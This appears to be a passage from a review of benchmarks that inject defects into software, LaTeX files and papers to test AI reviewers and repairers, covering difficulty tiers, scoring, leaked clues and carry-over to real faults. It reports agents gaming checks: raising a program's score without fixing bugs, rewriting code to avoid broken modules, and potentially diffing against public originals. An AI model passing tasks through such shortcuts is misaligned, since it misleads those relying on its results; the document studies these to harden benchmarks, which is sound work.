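Depth made almost no difference. The reason becomes clearer when detection is split into three steps. An agent has to reach the part of the screen with the defect, trigger the defect, and recognise that the result is wrong. (A display defect counts as triggered once the faulty element appears.) Of the 95 defects, Claude Code reached 90, triggered 79 of those and reported 69:

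94.7% × 87.8% × 87.3% ≈ 72.6%

Depth mainly affects whether a system reaches a defect, and Claude Code failed to reach only five of the 26 defects it missed. It reached another 11 but didn't trigger them, and it triggered the remaining ten without reporting them.

Depth might matter more with a smaller budget. Claude Code had found only 37.9% of the defects after 100 actions, and it may well find the deep ones later than the others. The comparison may also be confounded, because nearly all the deep defects are in the AI-generated imitation products, which may be easier or harder to test for other reasons.

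Some defects are difficult to trigger even when they are in plain view. In one, a "Create" button stops working once the user types anything into a search box, so an agent has to start a search and then try a seemingly unrelated button. None of the six simple agents found any defect of this pattern. In 92% of the cases where they reached one but missed it, they had never triggered it. Other defects are easy to trigger but hard to recognise. One Roman numeral converter turns 421 into CDXX, which is 420. An agent entered 421, saw CDXX, and wrote that the converter worked normally.

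The program around the model also affects which defects are hard. With the same Opus 5.5 model, the simple agent triggered 81.2% of the defects it reached, not far below Claude Code's 87.8%. But it recognised only 61.5% of the defects it triggered, while Claude Code recognised 87.3%. Claude Code has its own planning and memory, which may help it compare what it sees with what it did earlier.

Far symptoms should be difficult for the same reason. In the storage-bucket example, an agent has to remember the right name to notice the wrong one in the log. Claude Code found 50.0% of the far defects and 74.7% of the near ones. Wang and colleagues write that far defects are the hardest for every agent, but in their table the simple agent with GLM-5.3-Flash found a larger share of the far defects than of the near ones.

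The evidence on distance is weak for two reasons. There are only eight far defects, so each one changes an agent's recall on that group by 12.5 points. The near group also includes all 39 display defects, such as a cut-off label, which are generally easier because finding them requires no interaction. Claude Code found 33 of the display defects. Among defects that require interaction, it found 32 of 48 near ones (67%) and four of eight far ones (50%), a gap that finding one more far defect would have nearly closed.

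Results also vary from run to run. Wang and colleagues ran the simple agent four times with another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and its overall recall ranged from 15.8% to 27.4%. To measure the effect of distance, a builder would need many more far defects, several runs per agent, and a comparison with near defects of the same kind.

### Grading severity

A builder can also vary how badly wrong an error is. *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, from November 2026, defines three levels of severity for each of four types of error in scientific papers:

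| Type | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Misquotes a value by one standard deviation | Misattributes a method | Reverses the conclusion of a cited paper |
| Numbers | A second decimal place differs between abstract and body | Two digits swapped | Percentages add up to more than 100% |
| Mathematics | Wrong sign on a minor term | Wrong operator | Dimensions that make no sense |
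| General | A typo | Methods and results disagree | The abstract contradicts the body |

Four types and three levels make 12 combinations. The researchers made three altered copies of each paper and put four errors in each copy, one of each type. Across the three copies, every combination appears exactly once. One possible arrangement is:

| Type | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Subtle | Blatant | Clear |
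| Numbers | Clear | Subtle | Blatant |
| Mathematics | Blatant | Clear | Subtle |
| General | Clear | Blatant | Subtle |

This design keeps the number of errors in each copy low and tests every level of severity on the same papers. If detection rises with severity, it can't be because the blatant errors were in easier papers. The full set has 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers. Three errors are missing because one astrophysics paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors.

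The severity labels worked well within each type. The 12 reviewing systems mostly caught more errors as severity rose from subtle to blatant, and they ranked in nearly the same order at every level. The three strongest on subtle errors caught 57% to 73% of them. These were GPT-5.5 and Claude Code, both with detailed instructions, and Skepthical, a reviewer that the same researchers built from several specialised agents. Two small open-weight reviewers caught less than 5% of even the blatant errors.

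The severity labels aren't comparable across error types, and the researchers say they weren't designed to be. In astrophysics, the best result was 91% for numerical errors and 47% for citation errors, although both sets had the same mix of severities. The labels aren't comparable across fields either. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 caught 18% of the citation errors in astrophysics and 58% in machine learning.

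*Auditing AI peer reviewers* gives two likely reasons for this difference. General knowledge of the field was enough to expose 14 of the 45 citation errors in machine learning, but only four of 45 in astrophysics. The models also seemed to know the machine-learning literature better. Skepthical, which has to retrieve and read the cited papers, changed much less, from 47% to 53%. The errors may also differ, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the machine-learning ones.

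Because each copy contains four errors of varying severity, the researchers could also test whether a blatant error distracts a reviewer from a subtle one nearby. They found no measurable effect. The presence of other errors could still have an effect regardless of their severity, but measuring that would require copies with a single error, which the researchers lacked the resources to run.

Builders can assign difficulty tiers after the test, according to how many systems find each defect, instead of guessing in advance. In *GUITAR-Bench*, for instance, all seven agents missed the same 18 defects, which could form a hard tier. But the tiers would reflect the weaknesses of those seven agents, and a newer agent might find different defects hard. The method is also risky when builders only weakly check that each edit causes a real defect, because every edit that causes none would end up in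 the hardest tier.

### Keeping the planned mix

Checks on injected defects reject some kinds far more often than others, so injecting a planned mix once won't produce a benchmark with that mix. The kinds rejected most often may also be the hardest to find.

Suppose a builder wants 100 defects in a web application: 40 in the layout, 40 in controls that do the wrong thing at once, and 20 with far symptoms. The builder injects exactly those numbers, and the checks confirm 80% of the layout defects, 50% of the control defects and 20% of the far ones:

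| | Layout | Controls | Far symptoms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| Confirmed after one round | 32 | 20 | 4 | 56 |
| Share of confirmed defects | 57% | 36% | 7% | 100% |
| Still needed | 8 | 20 | 16 | 44 |
| Extra injections needed at the same rates | 10 | 40 | 80 | 130 |

A system that finds 90% of layout defects, 60% of control defects and 30% of far ones would have a recall of 66% on the planned mix but 75% on the 56 confirmed defects. It would appear nine points better only because the checks removed most of the defects it is bad at finding.

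Wang and colleagues deal with this by injecting defects in rounds. They plan 12 for each application and aim to match the mix of categories in the bug fixes they mined. After each round, a program counts the confirmed defects and assigns the next round's injections only to categories that are still below target. They also request more deep and far defects than they expect to get, because sites for them are scarce and many symptoms intended to be far turn out to be near. If a group stays short, they record the shortfall instead of filling it with other kinds of defects.

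The refills kept the categories close to their targets, but they couldn't make up for a shortage of suitable sites. Far symptoms remained rare, and each application ended up with two to 11 defects instead of the planned 12. In the invented example, the builder would need 80 more attempts at far symptoms. If the application had only 30 suitable sites left, they would yield about six more defects, for a total of ten. The builder could then accept a benchmark with too few far defects, or keep the planned proportions by cutting the other two groups to 20 each, which would halve the benchmark's size.

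Another solution is to keep the uneven set and weight the results, so that far defects count for 20% of the score however many there are. This removes the bias on average but makes the score less reliable. With only four far defects after the first round, each would be worth 5% of the score, and a lucky guess on one could change the systems' ranking.

Refilling and weighting both correct the number of defects in each group, but not a checking model's bias towards obvious ones. The builder could refill the far group to 20 defects and still have only easy ones. To detect this, the builder could record a measurable property of each defect before the check, such as the number of pixels it changes or the number of screens between the action and its symptom. If the confirmed defects differ greatly from the rejected ones on this measure, the group has become easier than its label indicates.

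## Scoring, leaked clues and workarounds

The builder of a detection benchmark has a list of the injected defects, so recall is easy to calculate. Precision, the share of a system's reports that are correct, is harder to calculate because nobody has a complete list of the defects in the original document or code. A report that matches no injected defect may be a false alarm, or it may describe a defect that was there before the injection.

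### Reports that match no injected defect

In *GUITAR-Bench*, Claude Code with Opus 5.5 filed 237 reports, and only 31.2% of them matched an injected defect. To find out what unmatched reports described, Wang and colleagues took 20 from each of five agents, half from open-source projects and half from AI-generated imitations. They replayed the agents' actions on the clean and altered versions of the applications and read the source code. Of the 100 reports, 26 described real defects that the applications had before the injection.

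| Agent | Reports that match an injected defect | Unmatched reports that describe an existing defect | Estimated share of correct reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | 31.2% | 11 of 20 | 69% |
| Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 12.5% | 8 of 20 | 48% |
| Simple agent with GLM-5.3-Flash | 5.6% | 4 of 20 | 24% |
| Simple agent with Qwen3.7-Plus | 7.3% | 2 of 20 | 17% |
| Simple agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 10.0% | 1 of 20 | 15% |

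The last column assumes that the sampled reports are typical of all the agent's unmatched reports. Each sample has only 20 reports, so the estimates are rough, and the 69% could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 82%. Even so, treating every unmatched report as false clearly penalises the best tester most.

Wang and colleagues therefore leave precision out of their main score. However, recall alone rewards a system for reporting everything it sees. They checked that over-reporting didn't explain the top result. The simple agent with Opus 5.5 filed 383 reports, many more than Claude Code, but found fewer defects. Still, when Claude Code ran GLM-5.3-Flash, only about one report in 23 matched an injected defect, and recall doesn't reflect the work of reading the other 22. A builder who scores only recall should at least publish the number of reports.

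Another remedy is to exclude known existing defects from the score, as Mehta and colleagues did for their fixed list of 19 violations. For open-ended reports, a builder could run several systems on the clean version, have people confirm the findings, and ignore later reports of any defect on the resulting list. A better system would still lose points for finding real defects that the earlier systems missed, so the builder would have to keep extending the list.

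A builder can also run the tested system on a clean copy. Suppose a system files 30 reports on an altered application, and six match injected defects. If 18 of the other 24 also appear when it tests the clean copy, the injection didn't cause them. The remaining six unmatched reports could be side effects missing from the defect record, or variation between runs. This method doubles the number of test runs and can't show whether the 18 reports are existing defects or false alarms, so somebody still has to inspect a sample to measure precision.

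### Checking the judge

Recall also depends on a judge, because agents describe defects in their own words. In *GUITAR-Bench*, a language model decides which reports match which defects. Wang and colleagues had two people check 60 of its decisions: 25 matches, 15 near misses, ten random non-matches and ten cases with far symptoms. The judge agreed with the two people's consensus on 96.7% (κ = 0.93). The people had agreed with each other on 93.3% (κ = 0.87) before reaching consensus, so the judge seems about as reliable as a second person.

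A sample of 60 could still miss rare false matches, which matter because there are so many pairs to judge. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 filed about 12 reports per application, and each application has about five injected defects. There are therefore roughly 60 possible report-defect pairs per application and more than 1,100 in total, most of which don't match. If the judge wrongly accepted 1% of the non-matching pairs, it would make about ten false matches, though some would involve defects the agent had actually found. The audit contained 25 near misses and random non-matches, and a judge with a 1% error rate would get all 25 right 78% of the time.

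A builder can measure false matches without human labelling by having the judge compare reports on one application with the defects in another, since nearly every match would be an error.

### Repairs that compile but lose text

A program can often check the repairs in a benchmark, but a single check may accept a bad repair. For example, a nearly empty LaTeX document compiles. Venkateshmurthy told the models in *TeXFix-Bench* to preserve all content and change only what was necessary. In one test, DeepSeek V4 Pro got the document to compile for 77.8% of the faults made by removing a package, but restored the original source exactly for only 5.6%. Some repairs loaded a substitute package, while others deleted the text that depended on the missing one.

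To measure this damage, Venkateshmurthy extracts the text of the repaired document and the clean version and calculates

similarity = 2*L* / (|*x*| + |*y*|)

where |*x*| and |*y*| are the lengths of the two texts in words, and *L* is the length of the longest sequence of words that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. If a repair deletes a 120-word paragraph from a 1,000-word document, *L* is 880 and the similarity is 1,760/1,880, or about 0.94.

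Venkateshmurthy counts a similarity below 0.95 as a material change. This limit is generous, since a repair could delete 95 words from that document and still pass. Removing "not" from a key sentence would barely affect the score. Of the repairs that compiled, excluding those identical to the clean source and those with no text to compare, 13.6% to 18.5% fell below the limit, depending on the model.

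| Model | Compiled, all attempts | Compiled, usable answers | Compiling repairs with materially changed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 84.2% | 84.2% | 13.6% |
| Codestral-2508 | 77.5% | 77.6% | 16.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.4% | 77.6% | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 71.0% | 82.8% | 16.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.8% | 86.9% | 13.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 64.9% | 93.8% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3.7-max | 56.7% | 94.4% | 13.9% |

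Venkateshmurthy emphasises that the models rank differently on preserved text than on compile success. Qwen3.7-max comes last on compile success but has the highest average similarity (0.971), while Llama 4 Maverick comes third and has the lowest (0.955).

Much of this difference comes from counting empty and unfinished answers as failed repairs. Among usable answers, Qwen has the highest compile rate and Maverick is almost tied for the lowest, so the two measures agree much more closely. Many of Qwen's answers hit a limit of 4,096 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). When Venkateshmurthy raised the limit and repeated 519 of those attempts, 90% produced a document that compiled. Benchmark builders should therefore report missing answers separately from failed repairs.

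The percentages of changed text include 2,501 Markdown repairs, which had an average similarity of only 0.85 because models freely reformat Markdown. Some of the "material" changes may therefore be harmless. The measure also ignores layout, as does the text comparison used to find inert edits.

### Recovering the score without fixing the bugs

*BuggyMLE* has a similar problem. In the tier with ten bugs per repository, Claude Opus 5.5 recovered an average of 92.2% of the clean version's score but fully repaired only 13.6% of the repositories. Wu and colleagues define recovery, when a higher score is better, as

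recovery = repaired score / clean score

This ratio can look high before an agent has done anything. If the clean version scores 0.90 and the bugs reduce the score to 0.81, an agent that changes nothing has a recovery of 90%. Wu and colleagues therefore also calculate progress:

progress = (repaired score − altered score) / (clean score − altered score)

An agent that does nothing makes 0% progress. An agent that raises the score from 0.81 to 0.87 makes 67% progress, although its recovery is 97%.

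Full repair requires three conditions:

| Condition | What it blocks |
|---|---|
| Recovery is at least 99% | Repairs that look plausible but leave the program performing badly |
| The main program still runs the modules that contained the bugs | Writing a new program that avoids the broken code |
| A language model confirms a genuine fix for every verified bug | Compensating for a bug elsewhere, or hiding its symptoms |

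An attempt by the small model Qwen3.5-9B at a ten-bug task shows why the second and third conditions are useful. The model spent 60 turns rewriting the main program and never edited the library files that contained the bugs. Its rewrite happened to avoid one bug, which had limited training to every fourth document, but fixed none. The attempt recovered only 60% of the score, so it would have failed on the first condition alone, but a stronger model might write a replacement good enough to meet that condition.

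Opus 5.5 met the 99% condition in 14 of the 22 ten-bug tasks (64%) but fully repaired only three. In ten of the tasks, its code ranked higher than the clean version on the competition leaderboard. Wu and colleagues explain that strong models make up for unfixed bugs by improving other parts of the program. That result doesn't show that Opus found the bugs, though it might satisfy someone who just wants accurate predictions. The choice of measure also changes the ranking, because Claude Sonnet 5.5 recovered less of the score on average (86.4%) but fully repaired seven tasks.

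The extra conditions matter only when a repository has several bugs. When each repository had one bug, the results were the same whether success meant recovering the score or fully repairing the program.

The third condition introduces another judge, Claude Haiku 5.5. One wrong rejection fails the whole task, so the risk of error grows with the number of bugs. If the judge wrongly rejected 3% of genuine fixes, independently of one another, a perfect repair of ten bugs would pass about 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰), and a perfect repair of 50 bugs would pass about 22% of the time. Wu and colleagues had an expert check the realism of 30 bugs, but that doesn't test the judge's decisions about repairs. An audit like the one for *GUITAR-Bench* would be even more useful here, because the risk of a wrong rejection adds up across bugs.

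### Clues left by the injection

A system may also find a defect through a clue that the injection left behind. *Diff-Based Code Corruption Using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (Szalontai, Verebics and colleagues, 2026) describes obvious examples in DebugBench, whose builders had GPT-4 put bugs into solutions to programming exercises. One program has a variable called `unclosedString` whose value begins "bug introduction". Others have expressions that contain the word "bug", or the comment "Here is the bug". These clues remained even though DebugBench's builders had validated the programs by hand. Of the benchmark's 1,414 Python programs, 832 can't be parsed, so Python itself would report an error.

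Szalontai and colleagues responded by training a model to write more natural bugs. They paired accepted coding contest submissions with similar rejected ones by the same person, which left 10,310 pairs after filtering. They trained the model to take a correct program and write a diff, a list of the lines to remove and add. When they had trained models to write out the whole altered program, the models often returned the original program unchanged.

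They then applied the model to 3,438 correct programs, generating ten versions of each. After they removed duplicates and versions that passed every test, failed to parse or differed too much from the original, 12,629 buggy programs remained. They didn't filter for names or comments that reveal the bug. The only protection against these comes from the training examples, since people who submit a wrong answer don't usually label their mistake. Writing a diff ensures that the program changes, but the diff can still add a comment that reveals the bug.

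*BuggyMLE* may leak a subtler clue through its comments. The agent that injects bugs often adds a comment to justify the change, sometimes inventing a fact about the data or a software library. Wu and colleagues consider plausible comments part of a realistic bug, since engineers do justify bad decisions. Such comments might also mislead a system into accepting the change. But if justifications appear mostly beside injected bugs, a system could find the bugs by looking for unusually defensive comments.

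The task instructions can also contain clues. Wu and colleagues tell each agent the clean version's score. On the author-identification task mentioned above, their trained agent reached an error of 0.4208, compared this with the expected 0.4156, and kept looking until it had fixed all ten bugs. An engineer often wouldn't know what a program scored before it broke. Without that number, an agent would have more trouble deciding when to stop.

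### Comparing the altered version with the original

The clean version may be the biggest clue. If it is public, a system with web access can download it and list every difference from the altered copy without understanding any of the defects. This is a particular risk for paper-reviewing systems that look up cited work, because the same search could find the original paper. A copy of the clean code may also remain in a repository's version history.

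Some benchmarks limit this risk. The agents in *GUITAR-Bench* see only screenshots and can use only the application's interface, so they can't compare source code. Wu and colleagues built the 22 benchmark repositories in *BuggyMLE* themselves, so no earlier public version existed. They also remove answer files before each attempt.

If the originals are public, a system with web access could find the injected defects by comparing the altered version with the original. Benchmark builders can check for this by logging the system's downloads and comparing its results with and without web access. They can also add harmless edits. If the system reports or reverses almost all of these with web access but few without it, it is probably using the original.

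### Testing the injection itself

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions an injection must meet before its results count as evidence. The benchmark tests programs that examine records of AI agents' runs to find out what went wrong. Some records come from real failures, and others contain one of two injected faults. In a "stale-state" fault, a step relies on an outdated version of a file. In a "dropped grounding" fault, the record no longer contains the information a step depends on.

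They require five things of an injection:

1. The fault corresponds to a documented kind of failure.
2. No simple detector can find it from marks left by the injection process.
3. Altered and clean runs are otherwise statistically similar.
4. The labels don't depend on any of the detectors being tested.
5. People have confirmed that the fault is real.

Their first set of 188 altered runs fails the second requirement. In a clean record, the links between steps follow a regular pattern, and each injected fault breaks it. A program that checked only the pattern found the altered step in every run. A detector could therefore score high on this set without understanding the failures.

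Zhao and colleagues tried to remove this clue in a second set by changing a value in the record and then rebuilding the links. They found too few places for stale-state faults, only 16 in six of 660 runs. Dropped grounding had 2,077 possible places, and none of the control tests detected a clue. However, Zhao and colleagues hadn't shown that the controls were powerful enough to detect one, so they call the result undetermined. Neither set has passed the human check. They publish the scores only as diagnostics and give them no weight as evidence.

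They also found a clue in data that they had adapted from another benchmark. The task is to identify tools that an agent has permission to use but doesn't need. In all 340 configurations from this source, the needed tool comes first, so a rule that flags every tool after the first finds all 510 unneeded tools with no false alarms. A language model's nearly perfect result on the same data is therefore weak evidence of reasoning. Zhao and colleagues had shuffled the order of tools in their own synthetic configurations, which prevents this shortcut.

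Length can also be a clue. In one collection of real agent runs, failed runs tend to be shorter. Zhao and colleagues tested whether information about the links between steps helped predict failure, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding this information raised the score by 0.147 over a simple linear model of length and event counts, but the gain disappeared (−0.005) when the comparison was a more flexible model of length and event counts.

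A bug in their scoring code discarded a model's entire answer if one tool's name didn't match exactly, and counted the model as having flagged nothing. This affected only five of 1,187 answers, but one of them covered a configuration with 622 tools. Excluding the affected answers from scoring raised the model's recall from 74.1% to 83.9%.

### Tests a builder can run

Most of these problems suggest a test that a builder can run before publishing:

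| Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Search the altered versions for words such as "bug" and for newly added comments | The results cluster around injected defects |
| Guess from position alone, such as always choosing the first item | The guesses beat chance |
| Predict which versions are altered from length alone | The predictions beat chance |
| Remove all comments and run the tested system again | Recall changes sharply |
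| Submit the altered version as its own repair | It passes |
| Submit a nearly empty document, or a program that avoids the damaged files | It passes |

A builder can also test whether surface style gives the defects away. For each artifact, the same model that injects the defects writes a harmless edit of similar size. The builder trains a simple detector to tell the defect from the harmless edit using only features such as line length, punctuation, name length and comment count. The builder must test the detector on artifacts it didn't see in training, because it may score well on the training artifacts by memorising them.

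With one pair from each of 100 test artifacts, guessing would get about 50 right, and 59 or more only about 4% of the time. A score of 59 or higher therefore suggests that style reveals which edits are defects. The builder should separately test injected edits against untouched passages, because a system might recognise a language model's writing without understanding the defect. If a system can recognise the writing, adding harmless edits by the same model makes that clue less useful.

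A detector that does no better than chance is reassuring only if the test could have found a clue. Suppose a clue lets the detector choose correctly 65% of the time. A test with 100 pairs would detect the clue about 90% of the time, but one with 30 pairs would miss it about half the time. The builder can check the test by adding a known clue, such as a slightly longer comment beside each defect, and confirming that the detector finds it.

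## Whether scores on injected defects carry over to real ones

A benchmark score can carry over in two ways. The level carries over if a system that finds 75% of injected defects also finds about 75% of real ones. The ranking carries over if the best system on injected defects is also the best on real ones. Someone choosing between two reviewing tools needs only the ranking, but someone deciding how far to trust a tool needs the level.

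### Mutants and real faults

Mutation testing assumes that programmers' mistakes resemble small edits and that tests that catch simple faults also catch complex ones. Offutt's evidence for the second assumption came only from mutants, but three later studies compared mutants with real faults.

*Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) compared how often tests detect mutants, hand-seeded faults and real faults in eight C programs. One program, written for the European Space Agency, had real faults recorded during its development. Researchers had put faults into the other seven by hand. Andrews and colleagues drew random test suites from large pools of tests and measured how many mutants and faults each suite detected. After they excluded mutants that were probably equivalent to the original program, the suites detected mutants about as often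 as real faults. The hand-seeded faults seemed harder to detect than real ones.

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, compared test suites that detect a given real fault with suites that don't, using 357 faults from five open-source Java programs (the Defects4J collection). For 73% of the faults, the suites that detected the fault also detected more mutants (versions of the program with an injected defect), and the correlation held after controlling for how much code each suite runs. Another 10% of the faults would have needed new or stronger mutation operators to show this link, and the remaining 17% had no link to mutants.

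*Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) added a control for the number of tests. A bigger suite kills more mutants and finds more real faults simply because it contains more tests, so the two numbers rise together even if killing mutants is otherwise unrelated to finding real faults. Among suites of the same size, the correlation was weak in both C and Java programs. Mutants were still useful, because the suites with the highest mutation scores found significantly more real faults than random suites of equal size.

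### A test suite doesn't read the code

Even a strong correlation in these studies would not establish that AI systems' scores on injected defects carry over to real ones, because test suites and AI systems find bugs differently. A test runs the program and compares outputs, so the code's appearance doesn't affect the result, but an AI reviewer usually reads the code, so its appearance can affect which bugs the reviewer finds.

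Suppose a function called `add_tax` should return `price + TAX`, where `TAX` is 20. One bug changes the plus to a minus, and another sets `TAX` to −20 in a settings file. With either bug, the function returns 80 instead of 120 for a price of 100, and any test of this function that catches one bug catches the other. A reader would probably notice the minus sign in `add_tax` at once, but would have to open the settings file to find the other bug.

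The number of reports an AI system files creates a problem like the one Papadakis and colleagues found with test-suite size. A system that files more reports will tend to find more injected defects and more real ones. A study that found a correlation across systems would therefore have to control for the number of reports, and probably for computing time, before concluding that injected defects have any predictive value.

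### Three kinds of fault in LaTeX documents

The most direct evidence for documents comes from *TeXFix-Bench*. Venkateshmurthy built two sets of 391 broken LaTeX files from the same original documents. The first set used simple text edits that deleted a brace, misspelled a command or dropped a package. The second used the operators that Venkateshmurthy had refined by studying real mistakes. Every file failed to compile, and three models tried to repair them all.

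| Model | Simple edits repaired | Operator faults repaired | Originals repaired only with the simple edit | Originals repaired only with the operator fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 91.6% | 85.9% | 42 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.5% | 81.3% | 60 | 24 |
| Codestral-2508 | 89.0% | 80.1% | 65 | 30 |

"Repaired" here means that the model's version compiled. The significance test, an exact McNemar test, uses only the last two columns, which count the documents where the two outcomes differed. DeepSeek had 84 such documents, split 60 to 24. If the two sets were equally hard, the split should be about 42 to 42, and one as uneven as 60 to 24 would be very unlikely (*p* < 0.001). The difference was also significant for Codestral (*p* < 0.001) and Grok (*p* = 0.007).

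Changing the injection method changed the score by six to nine points when the model and the original documents stayed the same. The models ranked in the same order, but three models with similar scores are a weak test of whether rankings hold across injection methods.

Venkateshmurthy then tested DeepSeek on real mistakes, drawing a stratified sample of 100 from the 168 faults the operators were based on. He dropped documents that used custom classes and one that didn't fail in the test environment. DeepSeek repaired 59 of the remaining 88 (67.0%).

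The drop from 81.3% to 67.0% is unlikely to be due to chance alone (a two-proportion test gives *p* ≈ 0.003). But the real errors come from different documents than the injected ones, so the drop could be due to the errors, the documents, or both. Only one model was tested this way, so the result can't show whether model rankings carry over to real errors. Venkateshmurthy calls it a case study, not an estimate for real errors in general.

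Differences between fault types explain part of the drop. DeepSeek repaired all nine real faults in mathematical delimiters and all five in brace balance, both of which are easy to inject. It repaired only three of eight input-encoding faults and one of four missing files, two categories that the LaTeX operators do not cover. Without those 12 cases, its success rate would be 55 of 76, or 72%, still nine points below its rate on the operator faults. It also repaired only four of ten undefined commands.

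The sample of real mistakes comes from forum questions, which probably overrepresent hard errors, but it leaves out crashes that needed changes in several places. The forum's accepted answers are also public, so DeepSeek may have seen some of the solutions in training.

### The same reviewers on two kinds of error

*RTLReviewBench* (2026) makes a similar comparison for chip designs. Twelve language models reviewed two versions of each of 42 designs, one with an injected mutation and one with a bug labeled "real". The "real" bugs come from code written by language models rather than engineers, but they were not made by applying a single mutation operator.

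The models missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews and the mutant in nine of 504. Recall differs only slightly, 94.4% against 98.2%, but the models missed real bugs about three times as often. Ten of the twelve models showed the same pattern. *RTLReviewBench* suggests that a mutant changes one visible symbol, while a language model's bug sits in code generated to look right. The 504 reviews cover only 42 designs, so they are less informative than 504 independent cases, and a few difficult bugs could account for most of the misses.

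The simulations that decide whether a design is correct were faulty, and this distorted the results much more than the choice between mutants and real bugs did. Before an audit of the simulations, most models seemed to miss 30–50% of the bugs from one generator. A benchmark builder who skipped the audit could easily have concluded that real bugs are far harder than mutants.

False alarms barely changed, because the correct designs were the same in both conditions. The models rejected 22% of these designs in one condition and 21% in the other. Replacing mutants with more realistic bugs therefore provides no new information about false alarms, which were the more common failure in this benchmark.

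For scientific papers, Nguyen and colleagues ran the same reviewing systems on injected errors and on real conference papers. The real papers have no list of known errors, so the second test uses signs of quality instead: citations, awards, acceptance decisions and reviewers' scores. A system does well if it writes more comments about the weaker paper in a pair. Guessing would get 50%. These are the results for six models in the OpenAIReview program:

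| Model | Injected errors found | Pairs where the weaker paper got more comments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.1% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.8% | 60% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 52.6% | 80% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 45.4% | 62% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 33.0% | 61% |

GPT-5.5 ranks first on both measures, but the rankings of the other models agree only loosely. The rank correlation is about 0.54, which could easily arise by chance with six models. With a single prompt instead of OpenAIReview, DeepSeek found only 31.0% of the injected errors but ordered 80% of the pairs correctly. OpenAIReview therefore raised DeepSeek's recall by 25 points but apparently made it worse at telling strong papers from weak ones. The 80% is somewhat inflated, since Nguyen and colleagues report it as the best result among several models with that prompt.

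The two tests measure different abilities, and a good score on one is poor evidence of a good score on the other. A weak paper may be dull but have few outright errors, and a highly cited one may contain a wrong equation. This doesn't show that injected errors are unrealistic.

Nguyen and colleagues also opened OpenAIReview to the public and collected votes on 1,360 reviews. Likes outnumbered dislikes by 1.44 to 1. Most complaints were about false positives and trivial points, neither of which can be predicted from recall on injected errors.

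### Real errors in published papers

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 91 real errors in 83 papers. They started with withdrawn preprints and with comments on PubPeer, a site where readers report problems in published papers. They first kept about 27,000 reports that pointed to a specific place in a paper. They then removed older papers that models might have memorised, and errors that a reader couldn't detect without outside material, which left 273. Of these, they kept only errors that the paper's own authors had acknowledged and that a person could still see in the archived PDF.

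In 2025 the best model, OpenAI's o3, had a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. Newer systems have found a much larger share of the errors in at least part of the benchmark. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 29 errors in equations and proofs from 26 mathematics and computer science papers. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%). The Paper Assistant Tool, which divides a paper into segments and spends more computation on the difficult ones, found 26 (89.7%).

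Jayaram and colleagues print these results beside the original 21.1%, but that figure covers all 91 errors, including 27 duplicated figures that o3 never found in four attempts. It found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs in at least one of four attempts. Jayaram and colleagues also used a more lenient grader, which accepts any logically equivalent description of the error, and they warn that their numbers aren't directly comparable with SPOT's. The true improvement is therefore smaller than a rise from 21% to 90% suggests. With only 29 errors, the true rate behind the 89.7% could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 96%.

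It is tempting to set these numbers beside recall on injected errors, such as GPT-5.5's 71.6%, and treat the gap as the effect of injection. At least four other things differ:

- Kind of error. Almost a third of SPOT's errors are duplicated images, which benchmarks that edit a paper's text don't contain.
- Selection. SPOT's errors got past the papers' authors, and often past reviewers, but somebody later noticed them. Injected errors have passed a model's filter instead.
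- Density. Of SPOT's 83 papers, 76 contain one recorded error. The papers with injected errors that GPT-5.5 reviewed have a median of 46.
- Scoring. Son and colleagues require the right location as well as the right description, and count every unmatched report as false.

Readers could conclude from the same numbers that injected errors are much easier than real ones or slightly harder, depending on which of these differences they ignore.

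Litvak, whose test planted 100 errors in psychology papers, calls the unknown link to natural errors its most important limitation. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* likewise notes that its types of error may not match those in ordinary papers. Litvak suggests weighting results by how often each kind of error turns up in a random sample of real papers. If *w*ₖ is the share of real errors that belong to type *k*, and *r*ₖ is the system's recall on injected errors of that type, the estimate is

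expected recall on real errors = Σ *w*ₖ*r*ₖ

Suppose a system finds 90% of injected errors in numbers and 40% of injected omissions. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, it scores 65%. If real errors are 20% errors in numbers and 80% omissions, weighting by those shares lowers the estimate to 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50%. This weighting corrects for the mix of error types, but it still assumes that injected and real errors of the same type are equally hard to find.

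*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, includes a newer benchmark of 200 preprints, mostly in numerical analysis, whose authors later corrected errors in them. The corrected version shows where the original was wrong, much as the clean version does in an injected benchmark. But authors don't correct everything, so the list of errors is incomplete, and *K2-Horizon* doesn't penalise extra reports. This favours models that file many reports. GPT-6 Astra files about 15 per paper, while the others file two to seven. Researchers could test carry-over directly by injecting errors into the corrected preprints and running the same systems on these and the originals, with a fixed limit on the number of reports.

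### Realism ratings and training gains

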